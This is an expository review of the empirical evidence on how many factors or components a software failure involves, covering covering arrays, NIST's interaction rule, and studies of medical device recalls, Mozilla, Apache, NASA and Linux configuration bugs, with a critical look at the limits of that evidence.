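# How many components are involved in a composition fault: the empirical evidence

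## What it means for a fault to involve several components

A composition fault is a defect that stays hidden while the parts of a system run separately and causes a failure when they are combined. Software engineers have studied such defects since the 1990s, mostly as interaction faults. Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, note that a real system can have hundreds of components, and that components which are correct on their own may still interact to cause a fault. The empirical question is how many parts or conditions must combine to cause a failure. If two or three are usually enough, testers can check small combinations and skip nearly all of the complete assemblies, but this shortcut is of little use if failures commonly need ten.

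The same question arises for world models, which are formal descriptions of how an environment behaves, used to predict the effects of an AI system's actions. Engineers who assemble world models from a library of reusable components can check each component once, but forty components allow about a trillion selections (2^40), too many to check. Whether checking pairs and triples is enough depends on how many components a fault typically involves, and most of the evidence on that comes from ordinary software.

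### Faults, failures and factors

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a fault that makes a program fail only when "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2". A test at altitude 0 with a volume of 5 passes, and so does one at altitude 300 with a volume of 1. A tester who starts from normal settings and changes one at a time will therefore never see the failure.

Ordinary code easily produces this pattern. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide, gives an example in which one branch of a program runs if pressure is below 10, a second branch inside it runs if volume is above 300, and the faulty line is in the inner branch. The defect is in a single place, but the program reaches it only when both conditions are true.

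The guide uses the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' definitions of fault and failure. A fault is a difference between the program and one that correctly implements its specification. A failure is an incorrect result. One fault can cause many failures, or none for years if no input triggers it.

A factor is anything that can vary and may help trigger a failure, such as an input value, an option or a component. The interaction degree of a failure is the smallest number of factors that must take particular values for the failure to occur. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, called this the failure-triggering fault interaction number, or FTFI number. In their hypothetical example, a microwave oven's control module fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, so the degree is 2.

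The degree counts only the conditions the failure needs. A user who reports the oven's failure may also mention the model and the time of day, but neither counts if the oven fails without them. A setting that suppresses the failure does count. If the oven fails at High and 20 minutes except in defrost mode, being out of defrost mode is a third condition. The degree doesn't determine how often a failure occurs. A failure of degree 1 can go unseen for years if it needs one unusual value out of a million, and a failure of degree 3 can occur daily if its three values are common.

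### What a study counts as a factor

The degree of a failure depends on the list of factors the researcher starts with, and these lists differ a good deal. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, allow user inputs, configuration options, components and external events as factors. Other studies count machines or threads of execution, so the same degree can mean different things in different studies.

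The 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues uses the example of a server whose testers vary the memory, operating system, database size and number of connections, and run the same set of tests on each configuration. Suppose a failure needs two particular options and one unusual input. A study of configurations would record a degree of 2, a study of inputs on a fixed configuration would record 1, and a study that varied both would record 3.

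The number of factors in a failure can also differ from the number of components, because one component can contribute several factors. The guide lists nine configuration factors for Android phones, and three of them concern the keyboard: its type, whether it is hidden, and whether the hardware keyboard is hidden. A failure that occurs only with particular values of all three has degree 3 but involves one component. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) describes a real failure of degree 4 in a single medical device. The device failed only when it had administered a demand dose, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged.

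The recorded degree can also understate what a failure depends on. A study that treats each component as one on/off factor may record a degree of 2 for a failure that also depends on several settings inside each component. A part that is present in every configuration is never counted, even if the failure could not happen without it.

Rules about which parts can go together make the count even less clear. In one of the guide's examples, Internet Explorer runs only on Windows XP, so every test with that browser is also a test with that operating system. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) formalizes this problem as masking, in which every permitted test that contains one combination also contains another suspect one, so testers cannot separate the two. If Windows XP is faulty, testers cannot tell from any permitted test whether Internet Explorer is faulty as well.

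### Covering every small combination

Consider a system with three components, A, B and C, each of which is either off (0) or on (1). There are eight possible systems. A tester runs these four:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of settings (00, 01, 10 and 11), so the four tests trigger every possible fault of degree 1 or 2. For example, test 3 triggers a fault that needs A and C on, and test 4 triggers one that needs B on and C off.

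The four tests miss a fault that needs all three components on, since no row reads 111. The three components fail together even though each pair has run together without trouble. The rows 001, 010 and 100 are missing too, so the tests catch four of the eight possible faults of degree 3. Testers call this bonus incidental coverage. *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives a practical example in which four runs test Windows or Linux, an Intel or AMD processor, and version 4 or 6 of the internet protocol. It notes that Windows on Intel with version 6 is among the combinations that never occur.

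The single test 111, which switches every component on, triggers the three-component fault but misses any fault that appears only when some component is off.

A set of tests has t-way coverage if, for any t factors, every allowed combination of their values appears in at least one test. The four rows above have 2-way coverage, also called pairwise coverage. A covering array is a table with one test per row that achieves t-way coverage, and its designers try to keep the number of rows small. In Sarkar and Colbourn's notation, it has N rows and k columns, with v possible symbols in each cell, and any t columns contain each of the v^t possible combinations of symbols in at least one row.

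Deleting a test because it contains a combination that is not allowed can also remove the only test of an allowed pair. The guide's example with Internet Explorer has five parts and 72 possible platforms, and ten tests cover all the pairs. Two of the ten put Internet Explorer on a system that cannot run it, but deleting them would also remove the only test of Linux with IPv6. The remedy is to build a new array that excludes such combinations from the start, which in this case has nine tests.

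Mathematicians know the exact minimum number of tests needed to cover all pairs of on/off factors. According to a formula that Sarkar and Colbourn quote, N tests can cover up to $\binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}$ factors, so four tests handle up to three factors, six handle ten, and ten handle 126. The exact minimum is mostly unknown in other cases, and Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, lists only a few exceptions.

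### Twenty inputs with ten values each

The 2004 paper by Kuhn and colleagues gives a larger example, a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values. Exhaustive testing would need 10^20 tests. Testing only four-way combinations would still mean covering 48,450,000 of them, because there are C(20,4) = 4,845 ways to choose four inputs and each group of four has 10^4 = 10,000 possible settings.

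But testers do not need a separate test for each combination. Every test gives a value to all 20 inputs, so it covers one combination for each of the 4,845 groups of four inputs. If no two tests repeated a combination, covering all 48,450,000 would take 48,450,000 / 4,845 = 10,000 tests, which equals v^t, the number of settings of a single group.

No array can use fewer tests than that, because each test covers only one setting of any given group of four, and real arrays need more because some repetition is unavoidable. The paper's "back of the envelope" allowance for this repetition is a factor of two or three, which gives its estimate of roughly 20,000 tests.

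That estimate looks somewhat low compared with arrays that NIST later generated. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in an earlier article also titled *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, needed 3,019 tests for four-way coverage of 20 factors with five values each, which is 4.8 times the lower bound of 625. With six values, NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists 6,015 tests, or 4.6 times the lower bound. If a similar ratio held for ten values, the device would need closer to 47,000 tests than 20,000, still far fewer than the 10^20 needed to test every combination. These arrays come from general-purpose programs, and other constructions may need fewer tests.

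The number of factors has a surprisingly mild effect on the cost. The six-value table shows this directly:

| Factors | Tests for four-way coverage | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,713 | |
| 20 | 6,015 | 2,302 |
| 40 | 8,550 | 2,535 |
| 80 | 11,203 | 2,653 |
| 160 | 13,908 | 2,705 |

Doubling the number of factors adds a roughly constant number of tests, which is what logarithmic growth means. Sarkar and Colbourn explain it with a simple argument about random tests. Suppose a tester fills in N tests at random. Any particular t-way combination has a chance of 1/v^t of appearing in a given test, so the expected number of combinations still missing after N tests is

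$$\binom{k}{t}\, v^t \left(1 - \frac{1}{v^t}\right)^N .$$

Once the average number of missing combinations drops below 1, at least one array with N rows must have none missing, because the number missing from any array is a whole number. Each further test removes, on average, the same fraction of the combinations still missing. Doubling the number of factors multiplies the number of four-way combinations by about 16, but a fixed number of extra tests is enough to offset that increase. Solving for N gives a bound that grows in proportion to v^t log k when t is fixed.

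Random filling uses more tests than necessary. For the device with 20 inputs, the formula guarantees coverage only at about 177,000 tests. *Partial Covering Arrays* (Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues, 2016) states that a sharper bound, of order (t−1)v^t log k, is not far from the best that any method can achieve for large k. With t = 4 and v = 6, this bound implies about 2,700 additional tests each time k doubles, which is close to the last increases in the table.

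The number of tests needed depends mainly on how many values each factor has and on the degree t, the number of factors in each combination to be covered. The 2010 guide describes a panel with 34 on/off switches and about 17 billion possible settings, for which 85 tests cover every four-way combination. But the number of tests rises quickly with t. For the nine Android factors, with three to five values each, coverage takes 29 tests for pairs, 137 for triples, 625 for groups of four, 2,532 for five and 9,168 for six. Each extra factor in the group multiplies the number of tests by roughly four, so whether real failures need two factors or six makes a large practical difference.

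### When coverage is as good as exhaustive testing

In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues made the central claim that if every fault in a system can be triggered by a combination of t or fewer factors, then testing all t-way combinations is effectively equivalent to exhaustive testing. They assumed that each factor has a small set of discrete values and that the behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. The reasoning is that a fault of degree t or less causes a failure whenever a particular set of at most t factors takes particular values. A covering array of strength t has a row with those values, so that row triggers the fault.

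The paper concedes that nobody can know in advance whether a system satisfies the first condition. It suggests choosing t from the failure history of similar systems. NIST's interaction rule, the generalisation that most failures need one or two factors and progressively fewer need more, is based on such histories.

Whether a test set finds a fault depends partly on which values the tester chooses. Most real inputs are continuous or have very large ranges, so testers divide each range into classes that the program should treat alike and pick a few values from each. The 2010 guide describes a cash machine that should allow withdrawals up to and including 300 dollars, where a programmer has written "less than 300" by mistake. A test of 305 dollars passes because the machine correctly refuses the withdrawal. Only a test of exactly 300 dollars exposes the fault, which has degree 1. Even full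 6-way coverage will miss it if the tester left 300 off the list of values.

The condition about event sequences may not hold in control software. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing of Industrial Embedded Software Applications* (2020) reports an experiment in which researchers injected faults into programs that control trains. On average, pairwise tests found 52% of the faults, 3-way tests 57% and 4-way tests 60%. The researchers suggest that the faults may need more factors than earlier studies implied, and that tests might do better if they took account of the system's state and timing. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because a covering array of input values does not specify what happened before the inputs arrived, so t-way tests can miss a fault that depends on that history, whatever the value of t.

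Even when every condition holds, the guarantee is only that the tests will trigger the fault. Someone still has to notice that the output is wrong, which testers call the oracle problem. Kuhn and colleagues called it the most glaring of the practical difficulties in 2008, since 1,000 sets of inputs are of little help if the tester can't determine the right output for each. The simplest method is to watch for crashes, but this catches only the failures that crash. Testers can go further by writing assertions into the code, which are statements that must hold at a given point. Work on smart cards found 80 to 90% of errors this way. The most complete method is to build a formal model that computes the expected result for every test. For a module of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, writing the model took time and expertise, but the team then generated and ran 17,000 tests in a few minutes.

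The oracle problem is worse for composites, because the specifications of the parts may not determine what the whole should do. If one component reports distances in miles and another expects kilometres, each can still meet its own specification. A pairwise test will run the two together and trigger the fault, but the tester will see only a plausible number unless they can check the distance against a source independent of both components.

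## NIST's studies of failure reports

A tester using t-way coverage has to choose t first, and NIST bases its advice on that choice mainly on written accounts of failures. From 1999 to 2004, its researchers examined recall records and bug reports and counted the conditions required to trigger each failure. NIST calls the pattern they found the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* (updated in June 2024) currently states that most failures involve one or two factors, progressively fewer involve three or more, and "all or nearly all" involve no more than six.

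*Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, a set of slides by Kuhn (2016), instead uses the name for the earlier point that t-way tests give strong assurance if every fault needs t or fewer factors. That point follows from how covering arrays work, whereas the claim about real failures depends on evidence from the failure reports and could turn out to be false.

### Recalled medical devices

The first data came from medical equipment. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn found 383 manufacturer recalls for software problems in the US Food and Drug Administration's records for 1983 to 1997. None of the failures had caused a death or serious injury. Each record briefly described the problem and its cause, and the researchers could not get further details from the manufacturers. They could identify the type of fault in 342 cases, but the number of conditions needed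 to trigger it in only 109.

For each of those 109, they asked which conditions a tester would have had to set up to see the failure. One device displayed an error message instead of an equipment alert when used with old electrodes, which is a single condition. Another device's display stopped updating if a pump delivered a bolus (a single large dose) while in body-weight mode, which is two conditions. Only three failures needed more than two conditions, and the most complex was the four-condition pump failure described earlier.

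Pairwise tests would therefore have triggered 106 of the 109 failures, or 97%. Wallace and Kuhn give 98%, but NIST's later papers correct this. The pump failure shows that a failure's degree can be a poor guide to how hard it is to reproduce. A charged battery and an unchanged pump time are ordinary states, so the hard condition to reproduce was probably the passage of 31 days. A covering array would have included that value only if the tester had thought of elapsed time as an input.

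The other 233 recalls, about two thirds of the 342, are a serious gap in the evidence. Many of the manufacturers gave the cause only as "software error". Pairs would account for just 31% of the total if all 233 failures had needed three or more conditions, and for 99% if none had. The true figure is probably much nearer the top of that range, since a report may be vague only because the manufacturer didn't bother to write more. But failures that are hard to reproduce are also hard to describe, so 97% is more likely to be too high than too low.

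Wallace and Kuhn attributed 43% of the 342 faults to logic, 24% to calculation and only 2% to interfaces. The 2% may understate how often faults arise between components, because Wallace and Kuhn also observe that many logic faults came from developers who misunderstood how functions would interact. In one of their examples, a monitor had two cartridge slots, and a cartridge in the second slot could stop the monitor from sounding its alarm below set levels if it detected an artifact. They classed this as a logic fault, but it is also a composition fault involving two components.

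### A browser, a web server and a NASA data system

Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, turned to open-source projects, whose bug databases are public and more detailed. They reviewed all 194 reports for the Mozilla web browser that were marked as verified, fixed and critical, and 171 reports for the Apache web server. In both programs, more than 70% of the failures needed at most two conditions and roughly 90% needed at most three. None needed more than six.

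Counting the conditions took some judgement. In one Mozilla report, the "subscribe" window stays blank until the user enters a search term. Kuhn and Reilly counted one condition, that the window is open. A stricter reader would count two, because the user must also not have entered a term yet. Kuhn and Reilly don't report whether a second reader would have reached the same counts, and a difference of one matters a good deal in deciding whether testing pairs of conditions is enough.

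They list several ways the counts could be wrong. People who reported Apache bugs often listed all their configuration settings, when perhaps only one or two mattered, which would make the recorded degree too high. In Mozilla, a report might attribute the failure to a single function that in turn sets several conditions, which would make the degree too low. Some reports identified only the web page that caused the failure, without specifying what on the page caused it.

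Kuhn and Reilly's percentages also don't quite match their totals. They fit about 180 Mozilla reports rather than 194, and exactly 84 or 168 Apache reports rather than 171, presumably because the researchers left out the reports they couldn't classify. On those totals, one Mozilla failure and either three or six Apache failures needed six conditions. No other data set with published percentages contains a failure of degree 6, so the "six" in the interaction rule depends on between four and seven bug reports. Some of those failures may have needed fewer than six conditions, because the researchers made conservative assumptions when a report was unclear, as Kuhn and colleagues explained in 2004.

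In the same study, a condition often recurred across several Apache bugs, but almost every condition in Mozilla was unique to one bug. A tester can't cover pairs of conditions that nobody has listed, so a low degree is less useful for a program like Mozilla than it looks. Component libraries have an advantage because their components are known in advance, although the relevant settings inside each one may not be.

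The 2004 paper added 329 error reports from a large data management system at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which has many subsystems for collecting, analysing and storing scientific data. The reports came from development and integration testing, the stage at which engineers join subsystems, and had separate text fields for how each fault was found and resolved. About two thirds of the failures needed only one condition to trigger them, 93% needed at most two, and none needed more than four. This is probably the most relevant of NIST's early data sets for composition, although the paper counted conditions rather than subsystems.

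### The percentages side by side

The 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues combines these results with three later sets. Each figure in the table is the percentage of failures that needed at most the given number of factors to occur.

| Data set | Source of the failures | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Released products | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Mozilla browser | Development and beta versions | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
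| Apache server | Development and beta versions | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | Development and integration testing | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | Released products | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Denial-of-service vulnerabilities | Public vulnerability reports | 93 | 99 | 100 | | | |
| Collision-avoidance module (TCAS) | Errors planted by researchers | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

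The network security figures come from Bell's 2006 doctoral dissertation at North Carolina State University, according to NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*. The denial-of-service figures cover 3,045 weaknesses that let an attacker make a system unavailable. Kuhn and colleagues kept these figures separate because they represent only one kind of failure.

The TCAS row also needs separate treatment. Researchers had seeded errors in 41 versions of one module of this aircraft collision-avoidance system. The percentages depend on which errors the researchers chose to plant, so they are useful for comparing test methods but are weak evidence of how often real faults need four or five factors.

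The share of failures involving at most two factors varies widely between rows. A team that tested only pairs could have missed 3% of the medical device failures but 38% of the network security failures. Among failures that arose naturally, the share involving at most three factors varies much less, from 87% to 100%, and the share involving at most four ranges from 96% to 100%. So the data support any particular figure for pairs less well than they support the claim that three or four factors are usually enough.

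### Two cases in which pairs did poorly

Both early papers also cite a test of Remote Agent, an expert system that planned operations without human intervention on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Smith, Feather and Muscettola reported in a 2000 paper that their pairwise tests of its planner detected over 80% of the bugs that affected the correctness of plans or convergence (whether the planner found a workable plan). The tests detected only about half of the bugs in the engine and interfaces. Kuhn and Reilly give the two figures as 88% and 50%. They also note that pairwise tests found only 20% more errors than a simpler set that tried each value at least once.

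Pairwise tests missed half of the interface bugs, which is discouraging for anyone who joins components, because interfaces are where components meet. The missed bugs didn't necessarily need three or more factors, since some may have depended on untested values or on the order of events. Smith and colleagues didn't test combinations larger than pairs, so nobody knows how many of the missed bugs three-way tests would have found. They did suggest that the benefit of larger combinations would level off at some small number, and Kuhn and Reilly took their own results as support for this.

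Kuhn's 2016 slides contain a clearer example of failures that pairwise testing misses. NIST tested a network simulator called Simured for deadlocks, in which parts of the network wait for one another and traffic stops. The simulator has 14 settings and about 31 million configurations. A pairwise array of 28 tests produced no deadlocks, a three-way array of 161 tests produced two or three, and a four-way array of 752 tests produced 14. Any deadlock that needed only two of the chosen settings would have appeared in the first 28 tests, so all of them must have needed at least three.

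### Later claims about six factors

NIST's confidence in the limit of six has grown over time. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (2009) reported only that no seven-way fault had appeared so far, and in the 2010 guide Kuhn and colleagues called the evidence "certainly not conclusive". By 2016 Kuhn's slides showed ten data sets. The additions included sets from the MySQL database and NeoKylin, a Chinese operating system, and a second set from Apache. He reported that none of the ten contained a failure involving more than six variables. A 2019 tutorial from SBA Research, an Austrian research centre, repeated the claim.

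NIST now describes the limit as holding for all, or nearly all, failures "in thousands of failure reports". The evidence is weaker than that suggests, at least for the earlier sets. The medical, Mozilla, Apache and NASA studies together contain about 700 to 790 usable reports. The 3,045 denial-of-service reports bring the total into the thousands, but 93% of those vulnerabilities needed only one factor. The percentages for that set are also rounded, so as many as 15 vulnerabilities could have needed more than three factors despite the reported "100%" at three.

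Kuhn also describes a more direct check. NIST had written 36,626 conformance tests for the Document Object Model, a standard that programs use to read and change web pages. The tests covered every combination of a chosen set of input values. When the researchers ran covering arrays instead, the two-way and three-way arrays each produced 27 failed tests, and the four-way, five-way and six-way arrays each produced 72. Kuhn reports that the four-way array found every failure in the original set with under 5% as many tests.

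This kind of evidence is stronger than bug reports, because testing every combination of the chosen values would reveal any failures of degree 7. But Kuhn's figures include a pass or a failure for only 509 of the 1,818 four-way tests. The 72 failures also all come from one standard, and they may come from a few faults, since one fault can make many tests fail.

### Why failures might need few factors

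In the 2010 guide, Kuhn and colleagues suggest that few failures need many factors because few decisions in programs depend on many variables. Their evidence is a count of the variables in 7,685 logical expressions from five airborne systems. The expressions came from "if" and "while" statements, which decide which part of the program runs next. About 74% contained a single variable, 94% at most two, 98% at most three and 99% at most four.

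The NASA data system gives very similar figures, with 68%, 93%, 98% and 100% of its failures at the same four levels. In the other main data sets, failures tend to need more variables than the avionics expressions contain. Kuhn and colleagues think this is because testing and use remove the easy faults first. A fault that needs four particular values usually survives longer than one that needs a single value, so the faults that remain need more variables on average.

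The number of variables in an expression only approximates the degree of a failure. In the earlier example with pressure and volume, each check has one variable, but triggering the fault takes both. Conversely, an expression that is true whenever any one of ten warning lights is on has ten variables, but a single light is enough to reach the code behind it.

Nineteen of the 7,685 avionics expressions, or about 0.25%, had more than six variables, and the largest had 19. If the structure of programs explains the interaction rule, it explains why failures involving more variables are rare, but it gives no reason to expect a limit at six.

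*Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) presents a model that predicts how the mix of remaining faults changes as testing goes on. The model makes assumptions about the distribution of conditions in program branches and the proportion of t-way combinations that testers have already seen. For faults of any one degree, it reduces to a standard reliability model based on exponential decay. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2017) presented the work at a testing workshop in Tokyo, in *A Model for T-Way Fault Profile Evolution during Testing*.

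A simplified calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose that the faults in a new program have the same distribution as the avionics expressions, that every input has ten equally likely values, and that developers fix each fault the first time a random test triggers it. A given test has a 1 in 10 chance of triggering a one-factor fault, a 1 in 100 chance of triggering a two-factor fault, and so on. The expected fraction of faults of degree t that survive N tests is

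$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10^t}\right)^N .$$

After 20 tests, about 12% of the one-factor faults remain, but 82% of the two-factor faults and 98% of the three-factor faults do. The whole distribution changes as follows, with Mozilla's figures for comparison:

| | Faults left | At most 1 factor | At most 2 | At most 3 | At most 4 | More than 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100% | 74% | 94% | 98% | 99% | 0.2% |
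| After 20 tests | 31% | 29% | 80% | 94% | 98% | 0.8% |
| After 200 tests | 8% | 0% | 32% | 78% | 92% | 3.0% |
| Mozilla reports | | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 0% |

The row for 20 tests is very close to Mozilla's distribution, so the mechanism can plausibly turn a distribution like NASA's into one like Mozilla's. But this is weak evidence that it did, because 20 tests and 10 values were free choices that happen to fit. The same calculation fits network security less well. When one-factor faults are 17% of those remaining, it predicts that 76% of the remaining faults involve at most two factors, compared with 62% in Bell's data.

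Kacker and Kuhn report that their full model closely reproduces the recorded distributions. But they built it to explain those distributions, so a close fit is a weak test. A better test would be to count the variables in a new program's branches, estimate how much testing the program has had, and predict the degrees of its faults before anyone reads the bug reports.

The data sets don't fit very well with the idea that testing removes the easy faults. The network security products had been released, and as expected, few of their failures needed only one factor. But most of the medical devices were also on the market, and 97% of their failures needed at most two factors. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues found it surprising that failures in released products were no harder to trigger than those in software under development. According to the 2010 guide, NASA's failures were simpler because its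 data set was the only one from the development phase, but the guide's table lists Mozilla and Apache as development or beta versions.

Differences between the programs may matter more than the amount of testing. Kuhn and Reilly point out that medical devices may be smaller and less complex than browsers and servers. Medical devices also usually have few inputs, which limits how many factors a failure could need. If complexity is the main cause of the difference, a large composite with many interacting parts could have more high-degree faults than any of these programs, even when it is new.

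### What zero failures above six can show

A sample with no failures above degree 6 limits how common such failures are likely to be, but it doesn't show that there are none. If a share p of all failures have degree above 6, the chance of seeing none in n randomly chosen reports is (1 − p)^n. For NASA's 329 reports, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.9%. So even if the reports were a perfect random sample, they would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with nearly one failure in a hundred needing more than six factors. For the 109 medical recalls, the limit is 2.7%.

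Pooling the four early data sets lowers the limit to about 0.4%, but it treats very different programs as one population. This is risky because a limit calculated from one system can be badly wrong for another. NASA's reports contained no failures above degree 4 either, so the same calculation would put the share of such failures at no more than 0.9%. In Apache, the share was 3.6%.

About 0.25% of the avionics expressions have more than six variables. If a similar share of failures needed more than six factors, there would still be a 44% chance of seeing none in 329 reports, and a 14% to 18% chance of seeing none in the four early sets together. Finding none is therefore roughly what one would expect even if such failures occur at the rate that NIST's explanation suggests.

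The reports are not a random sample. Kuhn and Reilly chose Mozilla reports of bugs that developers had already fixed, and developers usually need to reproduce a failure before they can fix it. A failure that needs eight unusual conditions might occur once, never be reproduced, and so be missing from the sample. Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge part of this problem when they warn that people may have been finding the easier bugs.

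*The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*, by Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, gives some direct evidence that harder bugs need more factors. It compares "Bohrbugs" with "Mandelbugs". Bohrbugs depend only on direct factors, such as the input, and are often easy to reproduce. Mandelbugs involve at least one indirect factor, such as timing or the state of the surrounding system, and are generally much harder to reproduce. The analysis suggests that Mandelbugs need more factors. NIST also points readers to a larger study of how bugs appear, published by Cotroneo and colleagues in 2016. If the bugs that people fail to diagnose are mostly Mandelbugs, the reports leave out disproportionately many high-degree failures.

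Bug databases cover the most heavily used parts of a program best, because users report few failures in code they seldom reach. *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) cites NASA research which found that the number of faults per line can be over 100 times greater in rarely executed code than in frequently executed code. This doesn't prove that the faults in rarely executed code have high degrees, since one rare value is enough to make code run rarely.

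Other errors probably inflate the recorded degree instead. As in Apache, people who don't know what caused a failure tend to list everything that was true at the time. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Over-reporting would affect the failures recorded at degrees 4 to 6, and correcting for it would make the interaction rule look even stronger for the existing reports, but would not account for failures that nobody diagnosed.

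### Famous failures with low counts

Faults of degree 1 can cause serious accidents. In the 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues give the example of the USS Yorktown, a US Navy ship that was disabled when a zero entered in a database field crashed its network. They also count the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket as degree 1, because software failed to convert a number under a single operational condition, a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4's.

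The Ariane failure involved only one condition but two components. Engineers had reused software that had worked on Ariane 4, and the failure needed both that software and the new rocket. A count of conditions leaves out whatever is present in every run, and in a new system built from old components, that can include the combination that causes the failure.

The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft raises a different difficulty. Soon after landing in 1997, it began to reset itself at seemingly random times. The 2010 article on advanced test methods gives two conditions for the fault, which would make it degree 2: the spacecraft was collecting a particular type of data, and the load from medium-priority tasks exceeded a certain level. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues had described the same failure as the result of a complex series of events in which a high-priority task waited for a lower-priority one.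 Both descriptions are reasonable. A pairwise test might have set up both conditions and still missed the reset if the tasks didn't run in the order that caused it.

NIST's researchers exclude this sort of case from their strongest claims. Kuhn and colleagues wrote in 2004 that combinatorial testing may be less effective for real-time software and other programs that depend on event sequences, although it may still suit some of their subsystems. They called the method "pseudoexhaustive" for most real programs because testers can try only a few values from a continuous range. Kuhn's 2016 slides list timing, the choice of values and "more complex interactions" among the remaining problems.

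The last of these is the hardest to settle from failure reports. A system can be built so that it fails only when many parts act together, such as a power supply that overloads only when ten devices draw current at once. A rule drawn from past bug reports gives no protection if a new system has that structure. Bug records from configurable programs such as Linux provide a partly separate check on the ordinary cases, because researchers can examine the code and the fix as well as the failure description.

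## Configuration bugs in Linux, Apache, BusyBox, Marlin and Drupal

The source code of a configurable program shows which lines each option switches on or off, so researchers can often work out which options a failure depends on even if the bug report left some out.

Much of this work concerns product lines, families of programs that developers build from one code base by switching features on or off. A configuration is one complete choice of settings, and a variability bug is a bug that occurs in only some configurations.

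### A program with four variants

In *Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems*, Abal, Melo and colleagues (2017) explain the idea with a short program that has two features, INCR and DECR. The program sets x to 1, adds 1 if INCR is on, subtracts 1 if DECR is on, then divides 2 by x and prints the result.

| INCR | DECR | x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1 | prints 2 |
| on | off | 2 | prints 1 |
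| on | on | 1 | prints 2 |
| off | on | 0 | crashes |

The bug has degree 2, and one of its conditions is that a feature is disabled, so a developer who builds the program with every feature enabled won't see it. The compiler helps little with such bugs because the preprocessor removes the code of disabled features before the compiler runs, so each compilation checks only one variant.

Developers could repair this bug by making the division handle zero, by letting DECR subtract only when INCR is also on, or by adding a rule that DECR requires INCR, so that nobody can build the faulty variant. The right choice depends on what they meant the features to do. In the real bugs that Abal and colleagues collected, 60 of the 98 fixes changed only the ordinary code. The other 38 changed the conditions for including a piece of code, the rules about which features can go together, or a mixture.

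### Ninety-eight bugs from four projects

The collection contains 43 bugs from Linux, 23 from the Apache web server, 18 from BusyBox (a set of Unix tools in a single program) and 14 from Marlin, which controls 3D printers. Linux has 14 million lines of code and about 16,500 features, while the other three have between 551 and 821 features each.

Linux's history had over half a million commits, or recorded changes, so the researchers began with keyword searches. They searched first for phrases related to configuration, such as "if X is not set", and then for phrases related to bug fixes, such as "null pointer". They read the candidates, traced the steps that led to each error, and worked out which features had to be on or off for it to occur. At least two researchers validated the data. The work took several person-months.

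Abal and colleagues define a bug's degree as the number of features in its condition. This can be higher than the number of settings the failure actually needs. One Apache bug occurs when CROSS_COMPILE is on together with either WIN32 or OS2. The paper gives it degree 3, but two settings are enough to trigger it. The collection's only bug of degree 4 is a memory leak in Linux that needs the feature NUMA and any one of three others, so two settings are enough there too. The paper also lists the form of every condition, which makes it possible to recount the bugs by the smallest number of settings needed:

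| Degree | Features in the condition | Cumulative share | Settings needed | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 bugs | 42% | 41 bugs | 42% |
| 2 | 35 | 78% | 42 | 85% |
| 3 | 17 | 95% | 11 | 96% |
| 4 | 1 | 96% | 0 | 96% |
| 5 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 100% |

The second count fits the usual definition of interaction degree better, and it makes testing pairs of features look more adequate. But someone who has already tested each feature separately cares mostly about the 57 interaction bugs, which involve at least two features. Pairs account for 61% of these bugs by the paper's count and 74% by the second count.

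The paper's cumulative shares for two and three features are very close to those Kuhn and Reilly found for Mozilla. This similarity supports the interaction rule less than it appears to, because Kuhn and Reilly counted inputs and user actions as well as options, whereas the figures here count only features. Many of these bugs also need a particular input, so their degrees would be higher if inputs were counted.

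Abal and colleagues warn against drawing statistical conclusions about other bugs from their figures, which they print in grey to emphasise the point. They wanted a varied collection rather than a random sample. They gave low priority to very complex commits and left out any bug whose path to the error they couldn't reconstruct. They acknowledge that this may have biased the collection towards simpler, reproducible bugs. Like NIST's researchers, they also saw only bugs that someone had already found and fixed. So although 95% of the bugs in this collection involve at most three features, the true share for Linux or Apache could well be lower.

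Thirteen of the 43 Linux bugs involve three or more features, compared with nine of the 55 bugs in the other three projects. Larger systems may produce more complicated interactions, and Linux has at least 20 times as many features as any of the others. But different researchers analysed the other three projects, and the samples were chosen by hand, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is real.

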